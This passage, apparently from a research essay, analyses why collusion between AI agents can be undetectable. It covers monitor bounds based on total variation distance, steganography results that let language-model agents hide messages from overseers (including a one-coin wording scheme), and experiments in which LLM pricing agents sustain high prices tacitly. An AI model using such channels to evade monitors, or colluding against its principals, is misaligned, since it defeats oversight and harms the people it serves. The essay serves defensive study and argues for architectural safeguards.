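# Undetectable collusion between AI agents, and the case for defences that do not depend on detecting it

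## Agents, monitors and what "indistinguishable" means

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that takes actions and exchanges messages on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Developers increasingly give several agents different roles in one task and let them talk to each other in ordinary language. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines such a multi-agent system as two or more agents that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and affect each other through messages or a shared environment. Collusion here means coordination between agents that serves them or a third party against the wishes of the principals or the system's designer.

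A company might hand its supplier payments to two agents. One writes payment requests, attaching the invoice and a line of explanation. The other checks each request against the purchase order and approves or rejects it. A monitor, which may be a person or another program, reads every message between them and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Suppose the agents let through inflated invoices from one supplier, but the requests have the usual form, the approvals have the usual wording, the amounts are plausible, and no message mentions an arrangement. It is unclear what evidence the monitor could use to detect the problem.

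It matters little here whether an outsider tampered with both models or the collusion emerged from their training. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that the visible damage can be the same in both cases, although the remedy differs.

A competent reader will spot collusion when the agents agree to it in plain words. In the experiments of *Sticky Collusion* (2026), two agents submit verdicts on each other's work, under a policy that each verdict must rest on the partner's complete raw log. The agents can talk beforehand, and a separate language model then searches their conversation for promises to accept each other's work. Detection becomes difficult when the agents write only what honest agents would have written.

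### What the monitor sees

The transcript is the set of messages and actions that a monitor can read. The monitor's view is broader and includes any part of the agents' behaviour or internals that reaches that monitor. One monitor might see a single message at a time, another the whole exchange, and a third a month of exchanges and the bank statements. Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, treat the view as a mathematical function that maps what happened to what the monitor sees. They study a harmful program that an attacker splits across several agents so that a check on each piece finds nothing wrong. The same definition of a view applies to the payment agents.

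A monitor's view can also include a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it writes. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to pick out patterns in them. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026), the monitor for simulated committees of agents receives each agent's public message and the activations that produced it, but not the agents' instructions or the private channel that the colluders share. A monitor limited to text receives only the public messages.

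A monitor has to distinguish collusion from benign traffic, meaning what agents produce when they are not colluding. Mohsin and Rahman count ordinary honest groups as benign, along with agents that coordinate honestly in private, agents that refuse an instruction to collude, and agents that openly state a preference. In one of their tasks, which is close to the payment case, a review board decides whether to merge a code change with a hidden flaw, and colluders push for approval with what sounds like a reasonable engineering trade-off. Honest boards sometimes approve the flawed change too, so approval alone is weak evidence of collusion. A monitor tested only against honest agents whose behaviour never looks suspicious will seem more accurate than it is.

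A passive monitor only reads the agents' communication, while an active monitor also alters, delays or tests it. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, includes among the active methods audits, honeytokens (planted decoy data that exposes whoever uses it) and tests in which an overseer poses as a fellow conspirator. The payment company could insert a request with an obvious error and see whether the approver lets it pass. Such a test gives the monitor behaviour to examine that would not otherwise have occurred.

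### Detection as a test between two distributions

An episode is one payment request and its review. Honest agents do not write the same thing every time, so an episode has many possible transcripts, each with its own probability. These probabilities form a distribution, and colluding agents have one too. The monitor receives one transcript and has to decide which of the two distributions it came from.

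A monitor's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of collusive episodes on which it raises an alarm, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign episodes on which it does so. Neither rate is useful alone, since a monitor that always raises an alarm has a perfect TPR. Mohsin and Rahman therefore limit the FPR, mostly to 1%, and report the TPR within that limit.

How well any monitor can do depends on how far apart the benign and collusive distributions are, as measured by the total variation distance (TV). TV is the sum of the differences between each observation's probability under collusion and its probability in benign traffic, counting only observations that are more probable under collusion. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no observation in common. For example, if the phrase "as discussed" appears in 5% of honest episodes and 7%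 of collusive ones, and the episodes are otherwise alike, the TV is 0.02.

Collusion is indistinguishable from benign traffic, in a given view, when the TV in that view is zero or close to it. This has a strict consequence:

TPR − FPR ≤ TV

The proof is short. Write B(x) for the probability of observation x in benign traffic and C(x) for its probability under collusion. Any monitor, from a list of forbidden words to the most capable language model, amounts to a rule a(x), the probability that it raises an alarm on seeing x. Its TPR is the sum of a(x)·C(x) over all observations, and its FPR is the sum of a(x)·B(x). Subtracting one from the other gives

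TPR − FPR = Σ a(x) · [C(x) − B(x)]

The terms for observations that are at least as common in honest work as in collusion are negative or zero, so removing them cannot lower the sum. In the remaining terms, a(x) is at most 1, so replacing it with 1 cannot lower the sum either. The result is the sum of C(x) − B(x) over the observations that collusion makes more probable, which is the TV.

The argument does not depend on the monitor's intelligence, training data or computing power. Hu and Wang prove the bound for monitors of multi-agent systems, but the mathematics is much older and was central to an earlier dispute about detecting AI-written text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) used the TV to limit the performance of every possible detector of such text. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied with a case for detection, discussed below, in *On the Possibilities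 of AI-Generated Text Detection*. They also note that the bound is tight, because a detector that raises an alarm whenever the observation is more probable under collusion than under honesty reaches it exactly. That detector has to know both distributions, which no real monitor does, so real monitors usually fall short of the bound.

Researchers often report the AUROC instead, which is the chance that a randomly chosen collusive episode gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen benign one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The TV limits the AUROC too, to at most ½ + TV − TV²/2, or about 0.52 when the TV is 0.02. Hu and Wang point out that a high AUROC proves that the distributions differ, but an AUROC near 0.5 doesn't prove that they are the same, because the detector may be poor. Experiments in which every monitor fails are therefore evidence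 that detection is hard, but only a proof can establish that it is impossible.

The limit also depends on what the monitor observes, and observing more can change it substantially. Suppose honest requesters file in the morning or the afternoon equally often, and honest approvers do the same independently. Colluding agents also use each half of the day equally often, but always act in the same half as each other. For a monitor that watches only one agent, the TV between honest and colluding behaviour is 0. It rises to 0.5 if the monitor watches both.

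Checking more pieces separately does not have this effect. Hu and Wang analyse a monitor that examines each piece alone and raises an alarm if any piece looks suspicious. If the monitor has a 5% false positive rate on each message and its errors are independent, it would raise an alarm in about 40% of honest ten-message episodes. It can also detect more collusion, but without better evidence in the individual messages, this is mainly because its overall false positive rate is higher.

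### What a small distance means in practice

Suppose the total variation distance is 0.02 and the company accepts false alarms on 5% of honest episodes. The monitor can then catch at most 7% of collusive episodes. Flagging 5% of all episodes at random would catch 5% of them on average.

The rarity of collusion makes matters worse. If one episode in 1,000 is collusive, then 100,000 episodes contain 100 collusive and 99,900 benign ones. The monitor raises at most 7 true alarms and about 4,995 false ones, so an auditor who follows up every alarm opens more than 700 files for each real case. Stricter thresholds reduce the work, but they also lower the ceiling on what the monitor can catch:

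| False positive rate | Collusive episodes caught, at most | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7 of 100 | about 4,995 |
| 1% | 3 of 100 | about 999 |
| 0.1% | 2 of 100 | about 100 |

These numbers reflect two separate problems. One is that collusion is rare. At a 5% false positive rate, even a monitor that caught all 100 collusive episodes would produce 4,995 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 51 would be real. A better monitor or a second round of checks can reduce this problem. The other is the ceiling of 7, which comes from the TV and which no improvement to a monitor with the same view can raise.

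The ceiling is only partly a worst case for the defender, because a small TV guarantees that most collusion gets through on any one episode but not that the alarms are useless. If "as discussed" instead never occurred in honest episodes and occurred in 2% of collusive ones, the TV would still be 0.02, but a monitor that flagged the phrase would catch 2 of the 100 collusive episodes with no false alarms, which would be useful to the auditor.

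### Near and exact indistinguishability

So far the monitor has judged each episode by itself. But agents that collude once may do so again, and small differences can add up across episodes. Chakraborty and colleagues based their reply on this point. They argued that someone who suspects a social media account of being a bot has many posts to examine. Unless the human and machine distributions are identical, the TV between collections of human and machine posts approaches 1 as the collections grow.

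Over n independent episodes, the TV is at most n times its value for one episode. *Computing the partition function of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model is hard on average* (2018), a paper on a problem in statistical physics, has a short proof. A benign and a collusive episode can be drawn together so that they differ with probability equal to the TV. Across n independent pairs drawn this way, the chance that any pair differs is at most n times the TV for one episode, and the TV over all n episodes can't exceed that chance. If the TV for one episode is 0.02, it can reach at most 0.2 over ten episodes. At fifty episodes the bound reaches 1, the maximum possible TV, so it no longer rules anything out.

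Growth can be much slower than that. In *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, Kontorovich (2024) proved a lower bound that, for identically distributed episodes, grows with the square root of n, up to a constant factor and until the TV nears 1. According to *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026), both the fast and the slow rate occur, again up to constants, even when all episodes follow the same distribution. The single-episode TV therefore doesn't determine how many episodes a monitor needs. The table compares three versions of the telltale phrase, all with a TV of 0.02. The last column gives the approximate number of episodes after which a monitor could catch 95% of colluding pairs while wrongly accusing no more than 5% of honest ones.

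| Phrase in honest episodes | Phrase in collusive episodes | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 150 |
| 5% | 7% | 1,500 |
| 50% | 52% | 6,800 |

Chakraborty and colleagues put the number of samples needed on the order of 1/TV², which would be 2,500 here before constants. That fits the slower cases, but far fewer samples are needed when the cue is one that honest agents never produce.

These figures make detection look easier than it is, because they hold only if the monitor knows which cue to count and can tell which episodes belong to the same pair of agents, and if the pair colludes every time. A pair that colludes in one episode out of 1,000 shifts its overall distribution by 0.00002 instead of 0.02, so detecting it takes at least 1,000 times as long. Episodes may not be independent either, since agents with a memory can change their habits. The company also keeps paying in the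 meantime, so if the monitor catches a pair after 1,500 inflated invoices, the company has already lost the money on all of them.

All of this concerns near indistinguishability, where the TV is small but above zero. With exact indistinguishability, the TV for one episode is zero, so n times the TV is also zero, and a monitor with a million independent episodes in the same view can do no better than it could with one. Cryptography can partly answer whether real agents could reach zero, or come so close that no feasible number of episodes would help. It has proofs about hidden messages with this property under stated conditions.

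### The argument from undetectability to architecture

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* builds on such results. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues write that agents can coordinate in ways that are "indistinguishable from benign interaction, even under full observability of communication", and that some such attacks lie "fundamentally outside the reach of detection-based defenses". They conclude that systems need to be secure by design, with explicit upper limits on the harm that undetectable threats can do.

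A limit of this kind is an architectural defence. It is built into the system's channels, permissions, roles or incentives, and it works even if no one detects the collusion or identifies the colluders. For the payment agents, it might be a daily cap on their total payments, a fixed list of suppliers, or a required human signature on payments above a certain sum.

The text still gives monitoring a role. It warns against relying "exclusively" on detection and says that constraints on the environment "complement, and in some cases may need to go beyond" AI control, the existing research programme on keeping AI systems safe even when they try to subvert their safeguards. It devotes a section to better monitoring and calls for methods that look for the consequences of hidden communication instead of the communication itself. It leaves the formal treatment of undetectable threats to later work.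 Schroeder de Witt goes further in the 2026 note, suggesting that effective remedies may rely on incentives and on what agents know in common rather than on better monitoring.

Each step from one claim to the next needs its own support. A single valid construction is enough to establish that indistinguishable collusion can exist, but it does not show how often the payment company's own agents will behave that way, or whether they are able to. The claim about detection then follows from the TV bound, but only for the view in question. "Full observability of communication" covers the messages, but not activations or a count of the goods that arrived in the warehouse. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also limit their strongest warning about monitoring to passive methods, and an active test may separate the two distributions.

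The conclusion about architecture needs the most additional support, because the failure of one defence is not evidence that another works. A cap of €10,000 a day limits the damage on any given day, but colluders who take €9,000 every day for a year stay below it and collect more than €3 million.

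## Why a hidden message can be undetectable in principle

Steganography means hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking one so that nobody notices it. Encryption makes a message unreadable but leaves it in plain sight. If the payment agents exchanged encrypted text, the monitor could not read it but would have good reason to raise an alarm. If they used steganography, the monitor might find nothing suspicious. *Secret Collusion*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that under certain conditions AI agents can set up steganographic channels that look "entirely innocuous to any passive eavesdropper". This claim rests on theorems from cryptography, so how far it applies to a real system depends on what those theorems assume.

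### The prisoners' problem

The scientific study of hidden messages began in 1983 with a story about a prison, published in *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984). Two prisoners, usually called Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape. They can communicate only through a warden who reads everything and will separate them at the first sign of a hidden message. The prisoners worry that the warden will forge messages, so the warden lets them authenticate each of their messages with a code that only someone with their shared secret could have produced.

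Simmons showed that the prisoners could exploit this concession by giving up some protection against forgery in exchange for secret communication. He later described the exchange in bits in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*. If the code provides r bits of authentication, the prisoners can use a smaller number, l, for a secret message and keep r − l for authentication, without changing the open message. For example, if they use 5 of 20 bits secretly, a random forgery would pass once in about 33,000 attempts instead of once in a million. Under reasonable conditions, detecting that the secret channel exists would be as hard for the warden as breaking the underlying cryptography.

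The payment company is in the warden's position, since it cannot simply stop the messages that the agents need to do their work.

### Exact undetectability

Simmons had analysed one kind of channel. A general theory needed a definition of "undetectable", and Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, supplied one that researchers still use. Cachin treats the monitor's task as the test between two distributions described above, and measures how far apart they are by their relative entropy:

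D = Σ B(x) · log₂ [B(x) / C(x)]

B(x) and C(x) are again the benign and collusive probabilities of x. D is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and in that case Cachin calls the system perfectly secure. If D is at most some small number ε, the system is ε-secure.

With perfect security the total variation distance is zero too. With ε-security the monitor may do slightly better than guessing, and Cachin's bounds limit how much better. A monitor that never accuses an honest sender will miss a hidden message with a probability of at least 2^(−ε), which is 99.3% when ε is 0.01. At the same ε, a monitor that accepts false alarms on 5% of honest messages can catch at most about 8% of messages with hidden content.

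The relative entropy for n independent messages is n times that for one message, so at ε = 0.01 a monitor that never accuses honest senders needs at least 430 messages to catch 95% of dishonest senders.

Hiding the existence of a secret message is a stricter standard than hiding its content. Cachin gives an example of a system that hides only the content. Ordinary messages are strings of ones and zeros that always contain an even number of ones, while messages carrying a secret always contain an odd number. The warden can identify every message that carries a secret by counting the ones, even if the warden has no idea what the secret is.

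### A proof with one coin

A one-bit example shows that perfect security is possible. Suppose an honest requester introduces half its invoices with "attached is the invoice" and the other half with "the invoice is attached". A colluding requester wants to tell the approver whether an invoice is inflated. Both agents know the result of a fair coin toss that the monitor has not seen. On heads, the first wording means the invoice is inflated and the second means it is not. On tails, the meanings are swapped.

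The first wording appears on heads if the answer is yes and on tails if it is no, so its probability is ½ either way. The monitor therefore sees each wording half the time, as it would with an honest requester. B(x) equals C(x) for both wordings, so the relative entropy is zero. The approver knows how the coin landed, so it can read the answer with certainty.

The monitor can know everything about this arrangement except how the coin landed and still learn nothing. It can even know that the agents might be colluding and what each wording would mean on heads and on tails.

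The scheme still works well when the two options are slightly unbalanced. Cachin proves that if their probabilities in ordinary traffic differ by δ, the relative entropy is at most δ²/ln 2. For a split of 51% to 49%, that is less than 0.0006 bits. Even if the monitor knew which wording to count, it would need about 27,000 messages to catch 95% of colluding pairs while wrongly accusing no more than 5% of honest ones.

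The colluders can safely use each coin toss only once. If they used the same toss for two invoices, the two wordings would match whenever the two answers did, a pattern that honest wordings would not be expected to follow. To send a thousand-bit message, both agents must therefore know the results of a thousand secret coin tosses in advance.

### Undetectable to any feasible monitor

Cryptographers usually avoid this problem by accepting a slightly weaker guarantee. They let the two sides share a short secret key and require only that no one can tell the difference in a realistic amount of time. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn applied this approach to hidden messages in *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002).

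Their definition is a game whose rules favour the monitor. The monitor can collect any number of samples of ordinary traffic. It then gets access to a second source, which either hides messages in its output or produces only ordinary traffic. The monitor can choose the messages to hide, and it then guesses which kind of source it was given. Its advantage is its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. The system is secure if every efficient monitor has an advantage that is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k as the key length k grows.

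The word "efficient" matters because, with a short key and a long message, the two distributions can be far apart, and a monitor with unlimited time could detect the difference by trying every key. For a 128-bit key, though, a computer testing a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. The TV bound limits every monitor, but in this case the best monitor anyone can build may perform far below that bound.

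Hopper and colleagues also proved that secure steganography exists if and only if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. The usual candidate is multiplying two large primes, since recovering the primes from their product seems to be much harder. To show that one-way functions are enough, Hopper and colleagues used a known method for turning any one-way function into a source of bits that look random to every efficient test, then used those bits to hide messages in any channel with enough randomness. One-way functions are also necessary, because a secure way to hide messages is a weak form of encryption, and earlier work had shown that such encryption implies one-way functions.

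The existence of one-way functions is an assumption, but ordinary encryption with short keys relies on it too. Under that assumption, the theorem shows that efficient monitors cannot detect every possible scheme for hiding messages, though a monitor may well catch a particular scheme, especially a clumsy one. If efficient monitors could detect them all, one-way functions would not exist, and the company would lose much of the cryptography that protects its own payments.

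### What language models change

For a long time these results seemed to have little to do with real communication. To hide a message perfectly in ordinary text, the sender has to reproduce the distribution of ordinary text, and nobody knows that distribution. Quanta Magazine's *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media* quotes Cachin as saying, "For human-generated text, this is not feasible." Jessica Fridrich, who studies hidden data in digital media at Binghamton University, also ruled out a perfect match for photographs and other media that people make, because the true model is too complex. Older schemes had to approximate the distribution, and detectors could look for the errors.

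Text from a language model, by contrast, has a distribution that can be computed exactly. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anyone who has the model, its settings and the text it is responding to can compute the same probabilities. So if ordinary traffic consists of such text, a detector has no approximation error to exploit.

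*Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) proves that a method of hiding encrypted messages is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling of the encrypted message with ordinary text. The theorem assumes that the sender, the receiver and the monitor all know the exact distribution of ordinary text, that the sender and receiver already share a secret key, and that the monitor only reads.

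A coupling of two random quantities is a joint distribution that leaves each one's own distribution unchanged. In the coin example, combining the requester's answer with the coin gives an encrypted bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the two wordings are also equally likely. A simple coupling pairs each value of the bit with one wording. Someone who sees only the wordings still finds a 50:50 split, but the wording now reveals the bit, and anyone with the coin can use the bit to recover the answer.

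The same principle holds for any distribution of ordinary text. Earlier exact methods had worked only for restricted kinds of data, such as uniformly random bits. Couplings differ in how much information they carry, and one that makes the text independent of the message carries none. A second theorem identifies the couplings that carry the most. In experiments with a text model (GPT-2), an audio model and an image model, the perfectly secure method generally carried more hidden data per step than three older, less secure methods. Its measured relative entropy was about the size of the computer's rounding errors, while that of the older methods was many orders of magnitude larger.

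Those experiments used software with direct access to the models' probabilities. They show that the theorem can be put into practice on a computer, but they did not test whether agents built on current models can do anything similar while writing their messages. Zamir (2024), in *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models*, has since proved that a language model's responses can also carry a hidden payload while remaining indistinguishable from normal output to anyone without the key.

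### What the proofs require

These results all assume that the two parties have already agreed on a method, which agents trained or deployed separately may never have done. They also require ordinary output with some randomness, a channel that delivers messages unaltered, benign traffic that follows the assumed distribution, and a shared secret or some way to establish one.

A message can be hidden undetectably only if the honest output has some randomness. If the honest approver always writes "Approved." and nothing else, any other wording reveals the colluders, with no false alarms. In terms of couplings, the only way to couple a message with an output that never varies is to make them independent, so the output carries no information about the message.

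Hopper and colleagues measure randomness by min-entropy, which is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the most likely output. They require more than one bit of it in each block of communication, so no single output may have a probability of ½ or higher. Even fairly predictable agents can meet this requirement, because a block can span several messages. Suppose that the approver writes "Approved." 90% of the time and varies the wording otherwise. One message has only 0.15 bits of min-entropy, but seven independent messages together have just over one bit, which is enough. Predictable agents can therefore send less hidden information, or must send it more slowly, but they need only a small amount of variation to send some.

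The proofs also assume that messages arrive as the sender wrote them. Hopper and colleagues point out that a monitor that replaced every message with a fresh one from the ordinary distribution would destroy any hidden content. During the Second World War, postal censors did something similar, deleting innocent-looking sentences at random. Hopper and colleagues also show that hidden messages can survive smaller changes if the sender knows a limit on how much the monitor will alter.

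Altering messages can expose a hidden channel as well as disrupt it. *Public-Key Steganography* (von Ahn and Hopper, 2004) describes a warden who changes a message on its way to the receiver and then watches for a reaction to the hidden content. This warden can detect some of the paper's schemes that are secure against a warden who only reads messages. The paper also gives a scheme that resists this attack, but the proof assumes that all parties can consult an idealised random function and that a program can efficiently generate ordinary traffic. Language models satisfy the second assumption by design.

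A monitor can also test agents actively by posing as a colluder, but Schroeder de Witt warns that this stops working once agents can authenticate their messages to each other. This is Simmons's concession again, since a code that lets agents detect forged messages also lets them detect an undercover monitor.

Cachin called the match between theory and real traffic the crucial issue for any formal treatment of steganography. Encrypted text looks like random bits, so it is perfectly hidden in a channel where people ordinarily exchange random bits. This is true by definition but useless in a prison, because "no warden would allow the prisoners to use one-time pad encryption". A theorem about language model output has the same limitation. If the company's approvals normally come from a template, fluent prose from a model will stand out, even if it follows the model's distribution exactly. As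 Fridrich told Quanta Magazine, "Everything depends on what will be typical." Hiding a message therefore becomes easier as agents fill more of a company's traffic with generated text.

Even if text containing a hidden message perfectly matches ordinary text, there may be evidence elsewhere. In the Oxford Sparks article *New breakthrough enables perfectly secure digital communications*, Christian Schroeder de Witt gave the example of a steganography app on the sender's phone. A warden might also detect a secret from when messages arrive, so Hopper and colleagues include the time of each message in their definition of a channel. A proof that covers only the text does not apply to a monitor that can see more than the text.

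### Starting without a shared secret

Colluding agents may have no shared secret, for instance when they come from different companies and first meet in a conversation that a monitor reads from the first word. Von Ahn and Hopper note that hidden communication is then impossible against a monitor with unlimited computing power. The receiver has no information about the sender that the monitor lacks, and if the receiver holds a private key of its own, the monitor can find it by searching.

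Two parties can hide messages from a monitor with limited computing power for much the same reason that two strangers can set up an encrypted connection over the internet. In public-key encryption, anyone can lock a message with the receiver's published key, but only the receiver can unlock it. Von Ahn and Hopper proved that, under any of several standard assumptions that also support public-key encryption, a sender who knows the receiver's public key can hide messages for them without a previously shared secret. They also proved that two parties can establish a shared key through an exchange that looks like ordinary traffic. That result relies on the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, which says that certain combinations of powers are hard to recognise in arithmetic with large primes.

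Both results require randomness in the channel and a monitor that only reads. In practice, publishing a key can look suspicious, although the sender, who may be the only one with something to hide, does not have to publish one. If neither side can safely publish a key, they have to establish one through the conversation, and the receiver must then somehow learn that an attempt is under way. Von Ahn and Hopper describe this as the need for a one-bit secret channel. If both parties assume that the exchange is happening, they can check afterwards whether it worked. For AI agents, the question is then whether two models would make the same assumption unprompted, which is not a question about cryptography.

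Schroeder de Witt draws on this work and on a newer result by Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2026) to argue more broadly that capable learning agents don't need a shared secret key if the covert channel has enough entropy. The claim covers only passive monitors with bounded computing power. Without a key, it depends more on its other conditions, including suitably strong assumptions about what else the agents share that could help them coordinate.

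### When nobody knows the benign distribution

A theorem that assumes we know the exact distribution of ordinary text does not apply directly to real agents, because we don't know theirs. What an honest payment agent writes depends on the model, its instructions, the invoice and everything earlier in the conversation, and it may change with the next software update.

This is a problem for the colluders because they have to match what honest agents actually write, and their beliefs about that may be wrong. If the honest requester used the first wording 60% of the time, the coin scheme would reduce that to 50%. A monitor that knew to count this wording could then catch 95% of colluding pairs after about 270 messages, again with 5% false accusations.

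The receiver may also struggle to recover the message. In the exact setting it needs the sender's distribution to do so, but the requester may have private instructions or documents that the approver has never seen. Von Ahn and Hopper found this problem in another researcher's published scheme. The scheme worked when both sides knew the distribution exactly, but otherwise, for many natural channels, the chance of reading a message correctly approached zero.

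Other schemes require users to know less about the source. Cachin describes one that works for any source made up of independent repetitions of the same experiment. Its relative entropy per repetition approaches zero as messages get longer. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) achieves perfect security when each symbol depends only on a limited number of earlier ones. Users need to know that limit but nothing else about the probabilities. The paper also proves that some assumptions about the source are unavoidable, so no scheme can work for every kind of unknown traffic.

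Hopper and colleagues take a more flexible approach, which fits AI agents best. Their sender doesn't need to know any probabilities and only has to draw samples of ordinary communication. As von Ahn and Hopper observe, anybody who communicates can serve as a source of such samples. For example, a payment agent that writes honest requests all day is a very good source of honest-looking requests. But the proof assumes a perfect source, which can go back to the same point in a conversation and produce several independent continuations. A person can't do that reliably, and Hopper and colleagues call this the weakest point of their constructions. A program that runs a language model can do it easily. Whether an agent in the middle of a conversation can do it depends on its tools.

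The monitor lacks the same information, and in some ways it is worse off. Schroeder de Witt argues that agents which learn to cooperate can settle on any of many equally good conventions, and that chance events in training help decide which. A monitor that can't rerun the training generally can't verify that the agents' output has the right distribution. It can check that each action is reasonable, or compare some overall statistics, but a hidden message can pass both checks.

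In practice, the monitor has to estimate the benign distribution from examples, and it needs many of them. In the earlier case where a phrase appeared in 50% of honest episodes and 52% of collusive ones, a monitor that knew the honest rate needed about 6,800 episodes. If it has to estimate that rate from a record of equal size, it needs about 13,500 honest episodes and 13,500 from the suspected pair. The honest record must also be free of collusion. If the company builds it from last year's traffic and the agents were already colluding then, the monitor will treat their habits as part of normal behaviour.

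The company can choose the model and its settings, run it on the same invoices in isolation, and collect as much clean text as it can pay for. The colluders also leave a permanent record, so a better test may catch them later. But the company has to find the right feature to count among all the ways two sets of messages might differ, and small mismatches take thousands of messages to confirm even when it knows which feature that is. Because the benign distribution is uncertain, the colluders cannot prove that they are safe, but the monitor may still lack a test that works.

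## Collusion that sends no hidden message

Agents can coordinate unnoticed without passing any information in secret, because each can often work out from public facts what the other will do. Economists call this tacit collusion. No message or action has a hidden meaning, and a monitor struggles to detect the collusion because each one also has an innocent explanation.

Suppose the payment company buys its deliveries through a monthly auction, and two haulage firms use agents to bid. The lowest bid wins, and equal bids split the work. Both agents bid €10,000 every month. Each may have worked out that a lower bid would start a price war, but it may also be that the work costs both firms nearly that much, or that both agents tend to choose round numbers. The haulage firms may be content in any of these cases. If the agents are coordinating, they are working against the company, which set up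 the auction to get a competitive price.

### Focal points and shared models

Two agents that can't talk may still make the same choice if one option stands out to both. The economist Thomas Schelling called such options focal points. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how people use them to choose between options that are formally equivalent. Among prices near €10,000, for example, the round number is an obvious focal point. Schroeder de Witt argues that shared knowledge about the world is enough to give agents focal points, so they don't need to have met.

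Agents that run on the same model can make the same choice without communicating. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had language models set prices in a simulated market where each unit cost 1.00 to make. In the first round, with no earlier prices to react to, agents running Google's Gemini set a price of 3.00 and agents running Anthropic's Claude set a price of 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. Two sellers using Gemini would therefore have opened at the same price even if neither knew that the other existed. *More than Independent* (2026) cites similar evidence from coordination games, in which copies of a single model agree on an answer much more often than pairs of people do.

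Agents can make similar mistakes without colluding. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the errors of ten honest agents running on one model were so similar that together the agents were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using different models doesn't always help. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The paper suggests innocent causes, such as overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning.

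### How repetition keeps prices high

Sellers that meet repeatedly have a further reason to act alike. Lee's market has four sellers. If they compete, each charges 1.33 and earns 0.08 per round. If they all charge the monopoly price of 2.05, each earns 0.20. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34 in that round, a gain of 0.14. But if the others respond by pricing competitively for the next two rounds, that seller earns 0.12 less in each than it would have at the monopoly price, a total loss of 0.24. A seller that expects this response will keep its price at 2.05, even if no seller has proposed doing so.

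The theory of repeated games shows that sellers can sustain many outcomes in this way, from nearly competitive prices to nearly monopolistic ones. As Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) note in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, the theory does not predict which outcome a particular set of agents will reach. Researchers have to find that out by experiment.

The best-known experiment is that of Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two simple learning programs repeatedly chose from 15 prices, remembered only the prices of the previous round, and learned by trial and error which choices paid best in the long run. They could not communicate, and nobody had instructed them to collude. Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain:

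Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π is the average profit per seller, π_N the profit under competition and π_M the profit under monopoly. Δ is therefore 0 for competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. Across the learning settings tested, the average Δ was between 0.70 and 0.90. In one representative setting it was 0.85, and it fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

Programs that earn high profits may be colluding, or they may charge too much because they have learned badly. Economists call it collusion only if there is a scheme that rewards high prices and punishes cuts. To tell the difference, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its own price in response, and both then returned to the old level, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the programs had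 no memory, and so could not punish price cuts, profits stayed close to the competitive level.

These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. Language models are much faster. According to Lee, GPT-4 agents in a 2024 experiment by Fish and colleagues reached high prices within a few dozen rounds, with no instruction except to maximise profit. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises the evidence that those agents avoided price cuts partly because they expected retaliation. In the repeated auctions of *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, language models also colluded as bidders without communicating when there were few of them, and competition returned as the number grew.

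In Lee's own experiment, from September 2026, the results depended heavily on the model. The experiment used the cheapest model from each of four providers, with reasoning set to a minimum, and ran each market 20 times for 200 rounds. Four Claude sellers had an average profit gain of 0.79, four Gemini sellers 0.72 and four DeepSeek sellers 0.24. Four sellers using OpenAI's GPT never settled on a price. They mostly drifted above the monopoly price and earned less than they would have by competing. Mixing models did not reliably lower the profit gain. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers together reached 0.92, although a market with one seller of each kind averaged only 0.02.

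Whether Lee's sellers were colluding in the sense that Calvano and colleagues use is less clear. When a rival undercut them after round 30, Gemini sellers lowered their own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. Prices may have stayed high because the agents had stopped adjusting them. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00, which was so high that each earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

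What the agents say is therefore weak evidence of whether they are colluding. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine models and found no clear relationship between how honestly a model reported its reasoning and how collusively it priced. Collusion also depends on the setup around the model. Bichler and colleagues found that agents could keep prices high when they saw their rivals' past prices and named one price per round, but moved towards competition when they periodically set a range of probable prices from a summary of their own profits.

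### Dependent behaviour and collusive behaviour

To identify tacit collusion, a monitor must first establish that the agents' choices depend on each other or on something they share. It must then decide whether that dependence is collusive.

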